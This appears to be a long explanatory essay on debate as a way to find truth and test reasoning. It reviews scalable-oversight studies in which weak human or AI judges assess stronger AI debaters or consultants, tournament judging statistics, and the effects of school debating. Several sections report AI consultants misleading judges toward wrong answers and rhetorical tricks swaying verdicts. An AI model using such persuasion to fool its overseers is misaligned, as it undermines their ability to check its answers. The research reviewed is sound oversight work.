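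Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions, with AI models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. It clearly beat unaided judgement only when the debaters had an article that the judge lacked, and results on the other tasks were mixed. In another version, the consultant chose which answer to defend, and judges believed it as often when it chose wrongly as when it chose correctly. Adding an opponent made judges much better at rejecting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

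### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used claims about COVID-19, which people tend to feel more strongly about than an obscure science-fiction story. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics. Each person judged several claims, with copies of the AI model GPT-4o acting as debaters or consultant. The judges could question the models, which had reference sources to cite. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

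| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |

Debate raised the scores of both mainstream judges and sceptics by about seven points. Rahman and colleagues highlight that mainstream judges scored 15.2 points higher after debate than after consultancy, but about half of that gap arose because consultancy lowered their scores. Among sceptics the gap was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

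In their data, lone consultants who defended the right answer raised accuracy from 62 to 84 per cent, while those who defended the wrong one lowered it from 61 to 37 per cent. The two shifts are almost equal in size, much as they were when AI models could invent evidence about conspiracy theories.

Judges were also overconfident. On a squared-error measure of forecasts, where lower is better, always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so their confidence ratings after consultancy were less accurate than that baseline. Rahman and colleagues also tested climate claims, but only with AI judges, so the results for people cover only COVID-19 claims.

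*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people on subjects about which most have only weak opinions, such as quantum computers, 3D-printed organs and supersonic aircraft. Participants first stated a general belief, for instance whether anyone had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and then chose between two narrower statements. In the supersonic case, these were that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which is true, and that it paid for research and gave up. After reading a three-round debate between two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5, they chose again. The study analysed 507 people in five conditions, and each person read only one debate or consultancy.

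In the main debate condition, accuracy among 92 people rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In the consultancy condition, accuracy among 80 people fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. Confidence, measured on a 100-point scale, rose more after consultancy (from 57 to 73) than after debate (from 58 to 68).

Most people who changed their minds after a debate switched to the right answer. Of the 54 people who were wrong before the debate, 19 switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who had been right abandoned it. In the consultancy condition, people switched in both directions about equally often, with 16 of the 39 who had been wrong switching to the right answer and 18 of the 41 who had been right switching away from it.

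The rise of 16 points may overstate the benefit, because the debate group happened to start well below chance. People in two other conditions read the same kind of debate before discussing it with others. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose about ten points, from 48.5 to 58.6 per cent. In the main condition, most of the gain came from people whose general belief was false. Their accuracy rose from 20 to 44 per cent, so most of them still chose the wrong statement. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements, and no outside expert checked them.

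### AI judges and useful critics

AI judges gained less from the same debates. When Carro and colleagues let the judges keep their own opinions, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0, which could be due to chance, and that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5. When the researchers told judges to start from a true or false general belief, two of the five larger models improved by seven to ten points and the other three barely changed.

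Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and the larger models had probably already learned most of these facts. AI judges did better with the COVID-19 claims. GPT-4o scored 69.8 per cent after debate, about the same as people. It scored 78.5 per cent when Rahman and colleagues gave both it and the debaters a human participant's background and beliefs.

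Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for what predicts when an AI judge will benefit from debate. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic, run on the same model, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

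The table shows the change in the judge's score on a 100-point scale that weights recognising correct and incorrect solutions equally. The last two columns show the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem itself instead of just summarising what it had read.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
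| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings, although the first gain shrank to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. In all three, judges approved wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points. The critic was also better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge kept checking after the critic had spoken. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less. Because these two differences occurred together, and in only two pairings, the experiment can't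 show which matters more.

This critic had no assigned side. When a critic is free to agree and is usually right, its objection is some evidence that the solution is wrong, even before the judge reads the reasons. The objection alone would not be evidence if the critic had to object to every solution. In the three successful pairings, the judge's score came within three points of the critic's.

Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the successful pairings, judges who read only the opening statements reached the same verdict as those who read the full debate 94 to 99 per cent of the time. Elasky and colleagues' judges saw the whole problem and the proposed solution from the start, so this result may not apply to debates about a story the judges cannot read, where later rounds can bring new quotations.

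The critic's advantage may also help explain the other results. A person who knows little about quantum computers can learn a lot from two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, but another AI model has probably read much the same material.

### Juries and votes

One way to compensate for an unreliable judge is to ask several. If three judges are each right 61 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right about 66 per cent of the time, because two correct judges can outvote one who is wrong.

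Carro and colleagues tested majority voting by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three after the experiment. The majority was right in 43.1 per cent of groups before the debate and 62.5 per cent afterwards. When confident judges' votes counted for more, the figures were 45.8 and 65.3 per cent. Most of that rise came from the debate rather than the voting, since individual judges in a largely overlapping sample were right 61.3 per cent of the time. One misleading speech can also fool all the judges who read the same debate, so their votes aren't fully independent.

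Discussing the debate in small groups didn't make people more accurate. After three to ten minutes in a chat room, their accuracy had gone from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent. Groups do far better on logic puzzles, where one member can prove the answer to the rest. The chat room groups couldn't prove factual claims, such as that the United States banned supersonic flights, because the rules forbade looking them up.

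Discussion could make AI judges less accurate. Carro and colleagues assembled panels of three or seven AI judges and instructed some to hold a true general belief and others a false one. When every judge was a copy of the same model, those in a correct minority gave in to the majority more often than those in an incorrect minority (25.8 against 17.7 per cent in panels of three, and 16.5 against 8.6 per cent in panels of seven). In panels of three that had to reach agreement, accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent during the discussion.

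Judges with a false belief may have followed their instructions more stubbornly, so the result doesn't show that the false arguments were better. The pattern reversed when the panel mixed different models with different personas. In mixed panels of seven, 27.8 per cent of judges in an incorrect minority gave way, compared with 11.1 per cent of those in a correct one.

### What one verdict is worth

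Someone who relied on verdicts that are right 57.6 per cent of the time would be wrong more than four times in ten. If the judge is equally accurate whichever answer is true, each verdict has a likelihood ratio of 0.576 / 0.424, or about 1.36. That is weaker evidence than a single favourable study in the earlier reading method example, which had a ratio of 1.5.

Suppose a woman is 80 per cent sure of one answer when she hears that a judge has chosen the other. The table shows how sure she should still be of her first answer, given how often judges were right in each experiment.

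| Experiment | Verdicts that were right | Likelihood ratio | Her confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, one judge | 57.6% | 1.36 | 75% |
| Technology, weighted vote of three | 65.3% | 1.88 | 68% |
| COVID-19 claims | 70.1% | 2.34 | 63% |
| Hidden story, student debaters | 84% | 5.25 | 43% |
| Hidden story, AI debaters | 88% | 7.33 | 35% |

Only the debates about hidden stories give her reason to switch sides. Those debates used verified quotations, so the last two rows are a poor guide to debates where speakers can make things up.

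The 57.6 per cent in the first row is also uncertain. With 92 judges, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 47 to 67 per cent, so the result on its own is not clearly better than guessing. The evidence that debate helped comes from which way people changed their minds. Confident verdicts deserve somewhat more trust. When Carro and colleagues' judges reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, they were right 75 per cent of the time, but only 28 per cent of verdicts were that confident.

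If judges are independent and each is right slightly more often than not, their majority can be right more often than any one of them. But if each is right 57.6 per cent of the time, it would take more than a hundred judges for the majority to be right 95 per cent of the time. A tournament panel is much smaller, and its judges may not be independent because they all hear the same speeches.

### Questions with no answer key

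Most debating motions are about what people should do, so the verdict cannot be checked against any record. Carro and colleagues explain that researchers tend to avoid such questions because the subjects on which people hold the strongest beliefs, such as partisan politics, often have no agreed answer. An experiment on these subjects could show that a debate changed minds, but not that it improved anyone's judgement. Michael and colleagues also warn that debate may work differently on political and ethical issues.

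Researchers can check the answers to some parts of a policy question. In a debate on taxing sugary drinks, one issue is whether such taxes have cut sales elsewhere. The experiments give some reason to think debate would help a judge who hasn't read the studies, provided the speakers can't invent studies. Researchers could also score a forecast that a new tax would have the same effect, though only later. But they can't look up whether lower sales would justify a tax that falls hardest on poor households, even if that question has a true answer, and a judge who gets every fact right might still weigh the facts badly.

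The condition that Elasky and colleagues found is also hard to apply here. They advise anyone planning to use debate to check first that the critic classifies answers better than the judge. With code, they could check this by running the programs. On a moral question, finding out which of two people judges better would require already knowing the disputed answer.

Researchers can still test whether verdicts depend on things that shouldn't matter, such as which advocate argues each side. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) took 15 court cases on which appeal judges had disagreed. Four AI models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 versions of AI judges decided between them. The models were assigned sides at random, so each would win about half the time if only the merits counted. The stronger advocate typically won 58 to 71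 per cent of the time, depending on the judge.

Some of this influence may be legitimate, because a better advocate may find a better legal argument. Advocates did slightly better when Suttle and Lillis gave them the arguments from the real case. A verdict that depends on who speaks first is harder to justify. When the researchers reversed the order of the two sides for one pair of advocates, between 11 and 58 per cent of verdicts changed, depending on the judge.

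Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, turned this idea into a general test, in which a judge compares every pair of answers in a set, in both orders. A judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has made a mistake, whatever the right answer is. The best AI judges were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, and on complex tasks people were inconsistent in about a third of their comparisons. The test can give good reason to distrust a judge, but passing it is weak evidence of good judgement, because a judge who always sided with the longer speech would get a perfect score.

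## What winning debates shows about a person's reasoning

A debater who keeps winning on motions and sides she didn't choose must have some skill, and people often assume that skill is clear thinking.

### The argument for debate as a test

The argument for reading a debating record this way has two premises:

1. People who reason better find better arguments.
2. Judges recognise better arguments and vote for them.

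Even if people who reason better win more debates, someone who wins often doesn't necessarily reason well. Tall people score more points in basketball, but the top scorer in a school league may be short and very quick. To infer good reasoning from wins, one also has to know how much winning depends on other things.

The first premise is plausible for one kind of reasoning. A debater with fifteen minutes to prepare has to think of reasons, drop the weak ones and guess what the other side will say. But reasoning well also means working out which conclusion the evidence supports, and a debater with an assigned side never has to do that. Suppose Anna and Ben are partners defending rent control, and while they prepare, only Anna correctly sees that the evidence is against them. If they give equally good speeches, they get equal marks. Ethics Unwrapped's *Debating Debate* discusses a column by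 Ellis and Hovagimian that makes a similar objection to assigned sides, which is that debaters have to make the best case for a given position rather than seek the truth.

Assigning sides also makes debate a better test, because if debaters could choose, their records would partly reflect skill at picking the easier side. Random assignment also keeps speakers on one side from believing in their position much more, on average, than speakers on the other. At the debating competitions that Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele studied, proposition and opposition speakers initially agreed with their assigned positions to almost the same degree. But an individual debater may still happen to be assigned sides she agrees with. The AI debaters that Carro and colleagues (2025) tested were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed. If people are the same, a debater who is assigned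 such sides will look more skilful than she is.

The second premise requires judges who respond to the quality of arguments and little else. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one debate between AIs about a detective story and name the culprit. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's later speeches to add jargon, length, logical fallacies or an appeal to first impressions. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. Some of that shift may have been reasonable, because the longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason. The researchers also kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect. But only 30 per cent of participants could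 say which side was using the technique.

Debaters who succeed in front of trained panels also aren't necessarily the most persuasive in other settings. Hackenburg and colleagues found that in typed conversations, elite debaters changed people's attitudes less than AI did.

### An argument from Aumann's theorem

Another argument for using debate to test reasoning doesn't depend on a judge. A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, called debate the most obvious test of rationality and cited a theorem by the game theorist Robert Aumann. Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people have the same prior probabilities, update by Bayes' rule and have common knowledge of each other's current probabilities for a claim, those probabilities must be equal. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

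The commenter inferred that two perfectly rational debaters would end in agreement, and that the winner would be the one who had changed their mind less. In the commenter's view, the winner had been more rational on that question, because they started closer to the final belief, and was probably more rational on others too.

The theorem doesn't support this, because how far someone moves depends on what they knew beforehand. Suppose two vets both start with a probability of 0.5 that a horse has an infection. Clara has seen one test result, which favours infection by a likelihood ratio of 3, so her probability is 0.75. David has seen several other results, which together favour no infection by a ratio of 27, so his is about 0.04. When they pool their evidence, the odds of infection are 3 to 27, a probability of 0.10. Neither made a mistake. Clara moved 65 percentage points and David 6 because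 David had seen more tests.

The theorem also can't be used to rank two people by rationality, because it assumes that both are fully rational. If one isn't, nothing guarantees that they will agree or that their final belief will be sensible. A debater who never budges would get a perfect score whenever a more reasonable opponent gave in. The commenter tried to exclude such cases by requiring the debate to be "strictly rational", and admitted that such debates are mostly an ideal. But to check that a debate met this condition, someone would have to assess both people's reasoning, which is what the test was supposed to do.

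Agreement also doesn't show that two people have combined what they know. Suppose Clara sees how one fair coin landed, David sees how another landed, and both are asked the probability that the coins match. Each can only say 0.5, and each knows the other will too. They agree at once and neither changes their estimate, although they could settle the question by telling each other what they saw.

The theorem also requires shared priors, which real debaters rarely have. The argument does hold in one respect, since if two people have the same evidence on a question whose answer later becomes known, being closer to the truth is some sign of better reasoning. But writing down their probabilities would show this without a debate.

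### How often judges agree

If two experienced judges hear the same speeches and prefer different teams, the result depends partly on who judges the debate. In *Comparing Experienced Judges and Lay Judges*, Barnes measured this kind of disagreement at the 2014 HWS Round Robin, an invitational tournament for 16 leading teams. Panels of three experts judged 20 preliminary debates, each with four teams, and each judge wrote down a ranking before the panel discussed the debate.

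No expert panel began in full agreement, and in about 30 per cent of cases the initial rankings differed substantially. Barnes compared two judges at a time and counted how many of the six possible pairs of teams they ranked differently. His averages imply that two experts agreed on which of two teams was better 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for judges who ranked teams at random.

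Barnes also recruited 40 staff and students who had never done competitive speaking, gave them half an hour's orientation and had them judge the same debates in separate panels. They agreed with one another 64 per cent of the time, a rate that was not statistically significantly different from the experts'. After discussion, the lay and expert panels gave identical or nearly identical rankings in 44 per cent of cases, and never gave nearly opposite ones. But the differences added up enough that two of the four teams the experts sent to the final would have come eighth and ninth under the lay panels.

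These teams were all very good, so some disagreement was inevitable. Judges would probably agree more about a mix of champions and beginners. The similarity between experts and outsiders is mildly reassuring because it suggests that debating panels aren't rewarding qualities that only debaters recognize, but judges can also agree because they share a bias.

People may find it easier to agree about individual arguments than about who won. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, de Wynter and Yuan (2025) asked five professional annotators to assess debates involving AI models. Their agreement averaged 0.86 for features of the arguments, such as whether the reasons were relevant, but only 0.41 for the winner, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests that judges who agree about the parts of a debate can still weigh them differently.

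An AI jury did no better in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025). It was unanimous in only 23 of 60 debates and gave the opposition 72 per cent of the wins, although the researchers had designed the topics to be balanced. They left the jury's verdicts out of their main findings. *The "dirty slate"* (2005), a Texas Tech thesis on parliamentary debating, found signs in tournament results and surveys that human judges favour a political side.

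### Side, motion and speaking order

Debaters' results also depend on which position they are randomly assigned. In British Parliamentary debate, teams get 3, 2, 1 or 0 points for finishing first to fourth, so teams in each position would average 1.5 points if position made no difference. WUDC's *Motion Statistics* (2023) gives the average for each position on each of the nine preliminary motions at that year's world championships, with 64 debates per motion. "Government" teams support the motion, and opening teams speak before closing ones.

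| Position | Average points, all nine motions | Average points, Taiwan motion |
|---|---|---|
| Opening government | 1.48 | 1.09 |
| Opening opposition | 1.75 | 2.09 |
| Closing government | 1.32 | 1.06 |
| Closing opposition | 1.45 | 1.75 |

The Taiwan motion was that friendlier ties with China would be in Taiwan's interests. Opening opposition teams finished a full place higher on average than either government team. The gap between the two sides is about five times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The averages imply that position accounted for roughly 15 per cent of the variation in points on this motion, but only about 6 per cent across all nine motions. The position a team is assigned can therefore decide a close round without determining most of a tournament's results.

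The opposition did better on six of the nine motions. Barnes also found an opposition advantage, and it was larger among the lay judges, so the habits of the debating world probably don't cause it. But the closing opposition tended to do best in his data, while the opening opposition did best at the 2023 championships. Organisers therefore can't cancel the advantage with a fixed handicap.

Results can look fair overall but be lopsided on individual motions. WSDC's *Motion Statistics* (2025), from the world championships for school teams, shows 120 preliminary wins for the proposition and 110 for the opposition. On single motions, the proposition's record ranged from 9 wins and 20 losses, on whether the Vatican should recognise China's underground Catholic church, to 19 wins and 10 losses, on celebrity feuds. With eight motions and fewer than thirty debates on each, chance could produce a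 split as uneven as 9 to 20 on at least one motion about a third of the time, so this is weaker evidence than the Taiwan result.

Debaters expect some motions to be unfair. Edudrift's *Motion Statistics* reports that at one 2025 tournament where teams could veto motions, negative teams vetoed a motion that single-sex schools are in girls' interests 16 times, and affirmative teams did not veto it at all.

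In *Speculations on improving debating*, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has also debated, describes a format called American Parliamentary. The proposing team chooses its motion and prepares it in advance. It can pick almost anything that isn't too obviously true to debate, and many teams choose something close to that limit. Yet according to Ngo, the opposing team still wins most of the time. He concludes that debaters can find holes in essentially any argument. If he is right about the results, a win in this format may be better evidence of a talent for objections than of a sense of which claims are true.

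Speaking order also matters, but which speaker it favours varies. Liu and colleagues' participants named the culprit correctly 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41 per cent when it spoke second. This large gap may be due to speaking order or to easier mysteries, because the study used only four stories, and that side always spoke first in two of them and always second in the other two. In Carro and colleagues' sequential debates, by contrast, AI judges usually favoured the second speaker.

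When the winner is the side that gains the most votes, the result also depends on how popular each side was at the start. An analysis of 119 public debates published by Open to Debate found that sides with little initial support tended to gain votes and popular sides tended to lose them, especially in debates on science and technology. The pattern was much weaker for politics and economics. The vote totals also may not show how many people changed their minds. In *Winning a Debate*, O'Connell discusses an audience that goes from 20 per cent for, 60 against and 20 undecided to 30 for, 40 against and 30 undecided. The ten-point gain in support could mean that the side in favour won over a tenth of the audience and lost nobody, or that it won over a fifth and lost a tenth.

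### What more rounds can fix

Over many rounds, a debater will get good and bad judges and argue easy and hard sides. A simple model, with illustrative numbers rather than tournament data, shows how much this helps.

Suppose reasoning skill and persuasive skill are independent, and each has a variance of 1 across debaters (variance measures how widely a quantity is spread). A debater's score in a round is the sum of the two skills plus luck. Luck covers the side, topic and judge, has a variance of 4 and is independent from one round to the next. Averaging over n rounds cuts the variance due to luck to 4/n, but the variance due to the two skills stays at 2. The correlation between a debater's average score and his or her reasoning is therefore:

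correlation with reasoning = 1 / √(2 + 4/n)

The table shows this as the test's validity, meaning how well the result reflects the quality it is meant to measure. Reliability is how consistently repeated testing gives the same result, measured here by the correlation between two separate sets of n rounds. The last column assumes that skill and luck follow bell curves.

| Rounds | Reliability | Validity | Chance that the higher scorer of two debaters is the better reasoner |
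|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 63% |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 70% |
| 9 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 72% |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 75% |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.71 | 75% |

After a hundred rounds, the scores are almost perfectly repeatable, but they measure the sum of two skills, so the better reasoner of two debaters will still have the lower score about a quarter of the time. Further rounds barely change that, because the remaining error comes mostly from what the scores measure rather than from chance.

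The assumed amount of luck is plausible. In a model like this, if two judges agree on about 67 per cent of pairs, as Barnes's experts did, their impressions correlate at about 0.5. Barnes's experts heard the same speeches, so results from different rounds, with new topics and sides, should correlate less.

It is more doubtful that reasoning and persuasion are independent skills. If they had a correlation of 0.5, the upper limit on validity would rise from 0.71 to 0.87. However, debate may test reasoning less well among finalists than among beginners. Finalists tend to have a high total of both skills, and among people with the same total, anyone who reasons better must persuade less well.

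How much the limits of debate matter depends on the purpose of the test. Yudkowsky, in *Three Levels of Rationality Verification* (2009), distinguishes reputational, experimental and organisational tests. A reputational test puts a teacher or school through a real trial, such as a martial arts master fighting masters from other schools. Debate can work reasonably well as a reputational test, because someone whose arguments have only ever convinced friends will soon meet an opponent who can answer them.

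Researchers might compare two teaching methods by testing a hundred students taught by each. Yudkowsky points out that noisy measurements can work here, because luck averages out across enough students. Persuasive skill doesn't average out. In the model, a course that improves only persuasion by one unit raises debate scores exactly as much as a course that improves only reasoning by one unit, so researchers couldn't tell from the scores which course had improved reasoning, however many students they tested.

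An organisational test is used to make decisions about individuals, such as whom to hire or admit. It must have little noise and be hard to game. Yudkowsky expects a whole field to adapt to any test that people can game. Debate is weakest as this kind of test. If a university admitted students on their debating records, applicants would have a strong reason to practise whatever wins rounds, whether or not it improved their thinking.

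### Persuading without being able to judge

De Wynter and Yuan's study suggests that a debater might persuade people without understanding the debate. They collected 51 debates, 38 between a person and an AI model and 13 between two models. Most of the models followed a set of rules for educational debate. Fifteen listeners then heard audio versions. Those who didn't know that AI was involved reported changing their minds 62 per cent of the time, compared with about 35 per cent for the others.

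Four AI models then assessed the transcripts using the same criteria as the human annotators. On the scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the model closest to the annotators averaged only about 0.3, though agreement reached 0.6 on some criteria. The models' choice of winner matched their own argument scores 55 per cent of the time, while the annotators' choice matched theirs 73 per cent of the time. De Wynter and Yuan conclude that the models could argue persuasively without understanding the dialogue.

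Their evidence doesn't establish this, because the models that judged were not the models that debated. The researchers would have had to test the same model at both debating and judging to separate the two abilities. A model that disagrees with people about the winner may also still understand the debate, and the annotators often disagreed with one another. The mismatch between the models' scores and the winners they picked is better evidence, since it doesn't assume that the annotators were right. But a sensible judge may let one decisive argument outweigh several good ones, and the annotators were also inconsistent by this measure in about a quarter of cases.

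The judging models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, are also well behind current ones. In Elasky and colleagues' 2026 experiments, some newer models were good enough at recognising wrong solutions to help a weaker judge. But for both people and models, a debate score still reflects the arguments they produced and gives little direct information about how well they assess arguments when they have no side to defend.

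### Other tests of reasoning

Forecasting tests a person's reasoning more directly than debate does. People give probabilities for future events, and a scorer compares them with what happens, for example by squared error. The score doesn't depend on whether anyone finds the forecasts convincing, but luck still affects it. Suppose events of a certain kind happen 70 per cent of the time, and Anna correctly says 0.7 each time while Ben says 0.9. On a single question, Ben scores better 70 per cent of the time, because his forecast is closer whenever the event happens. Over a hundred independent questions, Anna's total squared error is lower than Ben's about 98 per cent of the time.

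More rounds of debate improve the ranking only up to a ceiling, whereas more forecasts keep bringing it closer to the quality the test is meant to measure. A forecaster can still get a misleadingly good score by answering only easy questions, or by exaggerating in a short contest where only first place wins a prize, as Ben's results on one question show. Knowledge and hours of research also raise a forecaster's score, and forecasting can't test views about what ought to happen.

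The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West tested people's ability to assess arguments independently of their own opinions. *How to test rationality?*, an online discussion of their argument evaluation test, quotes an item about a man named Dale, who thinks the government should continue developing a fuel-efficient jet engine because it could save $1.5 billion over ten years. A critic replies that finishing the engine will cost over $2 billion. Dale answers that the government has already invested $4 billion. Participants judge the strength of Dale's answer, assuming the figures are correct. His answer is weak because the $4 billion has been spent whether or not the project continues.

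The score depends on how closely participants' ratings follow the quality of the arguments, after a statistical adjustment for their own opinions on the issues. A passage quoted in *How to test rationality?* explains that Stanovich and West used the median rating of eight experts to measure quality. The test therefore depends on the experts' judgment, and they might share a mistake. Participants could also prepare by memorising common fallacies without checking their own beliefs for them. Muenchow, Richter and colleagues cite a study in which psychological scientists did better than first-year students at judging informal arguments and spotting fallacies. This is what we would expect if such tasks measure a real skill, though the two groups must have differed in many other ways.

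Bryan Caplan, the economist who criticised before-and-after voting, proposed an "ideological Turing test". A socialist, for example, writes answers as if she were a libertarian, and libertarians try to tell her answers from those of real libertarians. If they do no better than chance, she passes. The test rewards people for understanding an opponent's view rather than caricaturing it, which is a skill debaters need. But someone could pass by copying the other side's favourite phrases, and even a person who can imitate both sides perfectly may not know which is right.

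Organisers could also test the audience instead of the speakers, since listeners gain nothing by being eloquent and have no assigned side to protect. The organisers would choose questions with known answers and decide at random whether one debater, both or neither defends the truth. Each listener would estimate the probability that an answer is correct, and the organisers would score that estimate against the known answer. Afterwards the debaters could explain the tricks they had used.

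Liu and colleagues' experiment came close to this, since participants earned an extra 50 cents for naming the culprit. Only about half of them succeeded, which shows how hard the task can be. One debate per person would reveal very little about any individual, so a useful test would need dozens. But people who listened to that many debates might learn the habits of those who set the questions, such as a tendency to give the true side more physical evidence.

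### Changing how judges score debates

Most tournament remedies reduce luck without changing what the judges reward. Organisers can balance the sides, let teams veto lopsided motions or add judges. Barnes suggests putting two independent expert panels in each room, which would show how far their final decisions agree but wouldn't change what they reward either.

In the illustrative model, changing what judges reward improves debate as a test of reasoning more than adding rounds does. If judges gave persuasive skill half as much weight as reasoning, the correlation between scores and reasoning would be 0.77 after nine rounds. Under the original scoring, it could not exceed 0.71, however many rounds there were.

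Liu and colleagues suggest a checklist that makes judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections before they choose a winner. Among the participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the rest. But physical evidence may just have been a good guide in those four stories, so this result doesn't show that a checklist would work.

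Ngo would also change the questions, so that teams debate how to find out what is true instead of what is true. His model is a study of how much customers would pay for Uber rides. Because Uber rounded its price multipliers, customers could face noticeably different prices when demand was almost the same, and the researchers compared how many accepted. Two teams could each design a study like this and criticise the other's. He would also have teams compete to find the best way to achieve a goal, such as building community spirit in deprived areas.

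Debaters might think more originally if judges also rewarded creativity and boldness. But a bold design can be bad, and judges already disagree about who won, so adding another matter of taste could make them disagree more. They would also still be rewarding persuasiveness and eloquence.

Ngo's most ambitious suggestion is to let teams bet on relevant future events and to award points later to whichever team was right. The results would arrive long after the trophy was awarded, and many motions have no suitable event to bet on. But the judge's taste wouldn't affect those points. If the rules let debaters bet against the side they had just defended, Anna could get some credit for noticing that the evidence was against rent control.

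## What people and AI models learn from training to win debates

A student on a debating team spends much of her week reading, planning with teammates and working out what judges like. She could improve at any one of these without improving at the others, so her wins don't show what she has learned. Researchers have to test her outside judged debates to find out.

### Reading scores in Boston

In *Resolved*, Schueler and Larned (2024) studied 3,515 students in Boston's public schools who joined a policy debate team between 2007 and 2017. These students chose to join, and they already had better reading scores and attendance than classmates who didn't. Schueler and Larned therefore compared each student's test scores in debating years with that student's scores in other years.

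Reading scores were 0.13 standard deviations higher in years when students debated. That gain would move an average student past about 5 per cent of the others. In *Interscholastic Policy Debate Promotes Critical Thinking and College-going*, a working paper on the same data, Schueler and Larned equate it to 68 per cent of a year's learning in ninth grade. The share is large because teenagers' reading scores rise slowly, by about 0.19 standard deviations a year. Students with the lowest reading scores before middle school gained the most, about 0.24 standard deviations, while those with the highest gained about 0.10.

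Scores rose by 0.10 on questions that require analysis, such as finding the main idea of a passage or the evidence for a claim, compared with 0.06 on questions about grammar, vocabulary and punctuation. One would expect this pattern if debating caused the improvement, since debaters spend a lot of time looking for evidence in difficult texts and very little on punctuation.

Comparing students with themselves doesn't rule out every other explanation, because a student may join a team in a year when school is going well anyway. Maths scores, which offer a partial check, rose by about 0.06 in the debating years. Schueler and Larned take the smaller gain in maths than in reading as a sign that debating itself improved reading. But if the maths gain reflects a good year in general, nearly half the reading gain might too. Alternatively, debating may have made students keener on school and so raised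 their maths scores as well. Attendance did rise slightly, by 1.7 per cent.

Debaters were also more likely to finish high school within five years (80 against 68 per cent) and to go to college (53 against 41 per cent). These figures are weaker evidence because they compare debaters with similar students at schools without a team, and teenagers who volunteer for tournaments on evenings and weekends may be unusually determined. Schueler and Larned acknowledge that this could explain some or all of the difference in college enrolment.

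In a 1999 meta-analysis, Mike Allen and colleagues concluded that competitive speech and debate improved students' scores on critical thinking tests more than ordinary communication courses did. Some of the studies they included compared debaters with other students just once, so their results can't show whether debating improved students' thinking or better thinkers chose to debate. Steiner and Panetta (2021), in *Policy Debate Training*, cite a study of Chicago schools in which debaters' grades rose with every term they stayed on the team while other students' grades stayed flat, but students whose grades are rising may also be more likely to stay.

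### What a reading test leaves out

Someone can become much better at analysing a text without forming more accurate beliefs. Suppose Maya and Leo both spend a season debating arms sales and become equally good at finding the evidence for a claim. Maya uses this skill to look for weaknesses in her own views, and Leo uses it to collect support for his. Their reading test scores rise equally, because examiners choose the passages and the correct answers don't depend on the students' opinions. But Leo may end the year more confident about arms sales and no more accurate.

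Schueler and Larned call for better measures of critical thinking, including the ability to tell fact from opinion. Researchers could test accuracy directly by asking debaters for probabilities on questions with known answers, before and after a debate season, and scoring them the way forecasters are scored.

The Boston results also can't show that trying to win was what helped, because debaters had coaches, teammates and a year of demanding reading. A club that did the same reading and then discussed it without a judge might do just as well, but the study didn't include one.

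### How an assigned side changes debaters' beliefs

In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) tested whether people come to believe what they have to argue. They studied debaters at tournaments, which assign sides at random. If the two sides then hold different beliefs on average, the assignment must have caused the difference.

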